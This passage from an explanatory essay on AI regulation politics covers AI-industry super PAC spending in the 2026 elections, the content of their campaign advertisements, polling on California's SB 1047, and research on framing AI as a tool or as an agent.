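The opponents' largest political investment was Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future began in August 2025 as a $100 million network backed by a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" (Fortune, 2025). Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to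 Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

A rival network, Public First, supports stronger rules. Anthropic has given $40 million to the nonprofit at the network's centre. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic has stipulated that its money may not be used on elections, although Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries.

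Their biggest contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, came second. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the money did not keep a supporter of regulation out of the seat. It is also difficult to blame Bores's defeat on Leading the Future's spending, because nearly twice as much AI money supported him as opposed him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes an observer who found it telling that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result.

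The network's largest spending in a competitive race was $4.8 million, from two of its committees, to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for a Senate seat in South Carolina. She lost in November to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans backed by either AI network in close races also lost. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly in safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway. A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

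The number of winners is a poor measure of the network's influence. A candidate who was going to win regardless may still remember who paid for the advertisements. A state legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores might decide to sponsor a different bill, which would not show up in election results. At least some state politicians were not deterred. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked the industry's money in his campaign for the state Senate and won in June. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 about two weeks after Bores lost.

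### What the advertisements argued

The network's advertisements rarely tried to persuade anyone about the nature of AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat and found that they often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded an advertisement praising a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", and another promoting a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior". Committees on Public First's side also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience.

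Gober's advertisement came closest to the subject when it mentioned investing in technology to "defeat China". The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the network spent about $372,000 showing it. According to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025), an early advertisement against Bores did discuss AI law, criticising him for wanting states to regulate the technology. That criticism is about which level of government should act, and it would apply to a law on AI users as much as to one on developers.

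Leading the Future also funded a nonprofit, Build American AI, which spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements and signed up at least 500,000 supporters, at a little over a dollar each. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* describes advertisements that urged people to "beat China", keep jobs in America and oppose "state-by-state AI rules". One called for immediate action by Congress and could easily have attracted people who wanted more regulation.

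None of the advertisements in these accounts calls AI mathematics or a neutral tool. This suggests that the people with the most money to spend on the case against AI regulation did not expect those slogans to win elections. They may have left the slogans out without thinking them false, because political consultants use what they expect to move voters, and jobs, China and Donald Trump are more familiar subjects than mathematics.

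By mid-2026, the industry's case had changed in other settings too. Leading the Future asked for one national rulebook, the White House for a light one, and the trade groups in Illinois for clearer standards. Sinofsky still argued in July that governments were regulating something they did not understand. That remains a serious objection, but it is an argument for waiting and leaves room for regulation later. The claim that a model contains nothing for the law to regulate had become rare in the public campaign.

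### What the public thought

Both sides had commissioned polls on SB 1047 in 2024, and the results were far apart.

| Sponsor | What the question told people | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 9 July | Developers must test for safety, and are liable if a model causes catastrophic harm and they took no appropriate precautions | 59% | 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, 4–5 August | The same | 65% | 25% |
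| AI Policy Institute, 25–26 August | The same | 70% | 13% |
| California Chamber of Commerce | A new state agency would decide how companies can develop models, small start-ups might pay fines of tens of millions of dollars, and some say companies would leave California | 28% | 46% |

The AI Policy Institute favours regulation, and its question described the bill's main provisions accurately but left out all of its costs. The Chamber's question was worse. Its use of "small" was misleading, because the final bill covered a start-up only if it spent more than $100 million on computing power to train a model, or more than $10 million to fine-tune one that was already covered. The question also gave no reason why anyone might want the law, so someone who knew nothing else about SB 1047 would have been unlikely to guess that it concerned catastrophes.

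The gap of at least 31 points in support shows that most people knew little about the bill, since firm opinions don't move that far with the wording. The pollsters questioned different samples on different days, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of wording alone. Neither question tested the slogans. The Chamber wanted the strongest possible result against the bill, and its question cited fines, bureaucracy and lost jobs instead.

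Broader surveys give no sign that opponents persuaded the public. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, and was still 50 percent in 2025, after two years of campaigning. Republicans and Democrats were almost equally worried. According to Gold, Gallup found in 2025 that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. People can favour safety rules in general but dislike a particular bill, so these figures don't show that most voters would have chosen SB 1047 over SB 53. Concern might also have risen further without the campaign.

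In 2020, Ziv Epstein and colleagues ran an experiment on how describing an AI system as a "tool" affects people's judgment. It concerned a portrait that an AI system had helped to make and that sold for $432,000. Some participants read about such a system as a tool in an artist's hands, and others read about it as an agent that created the work. Those who read about an agent assigned less responsibility to the artist and more to the technologist who had built the system.

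The artist in that experiment corresponds to the user of a model, and the technologist to its developer. If the result carries over, calling AI a tool shifts blame towards users, as the neutrality argument does, and calling it a "mysterious creature", as Clark did, shifts blame towards companies like his own. But Epstein and colleagues asked who deserved credit or blame for a picture, not whether the law should make developers test their models. A person might well hold the user responsible for a crime and still want the law to require testing.
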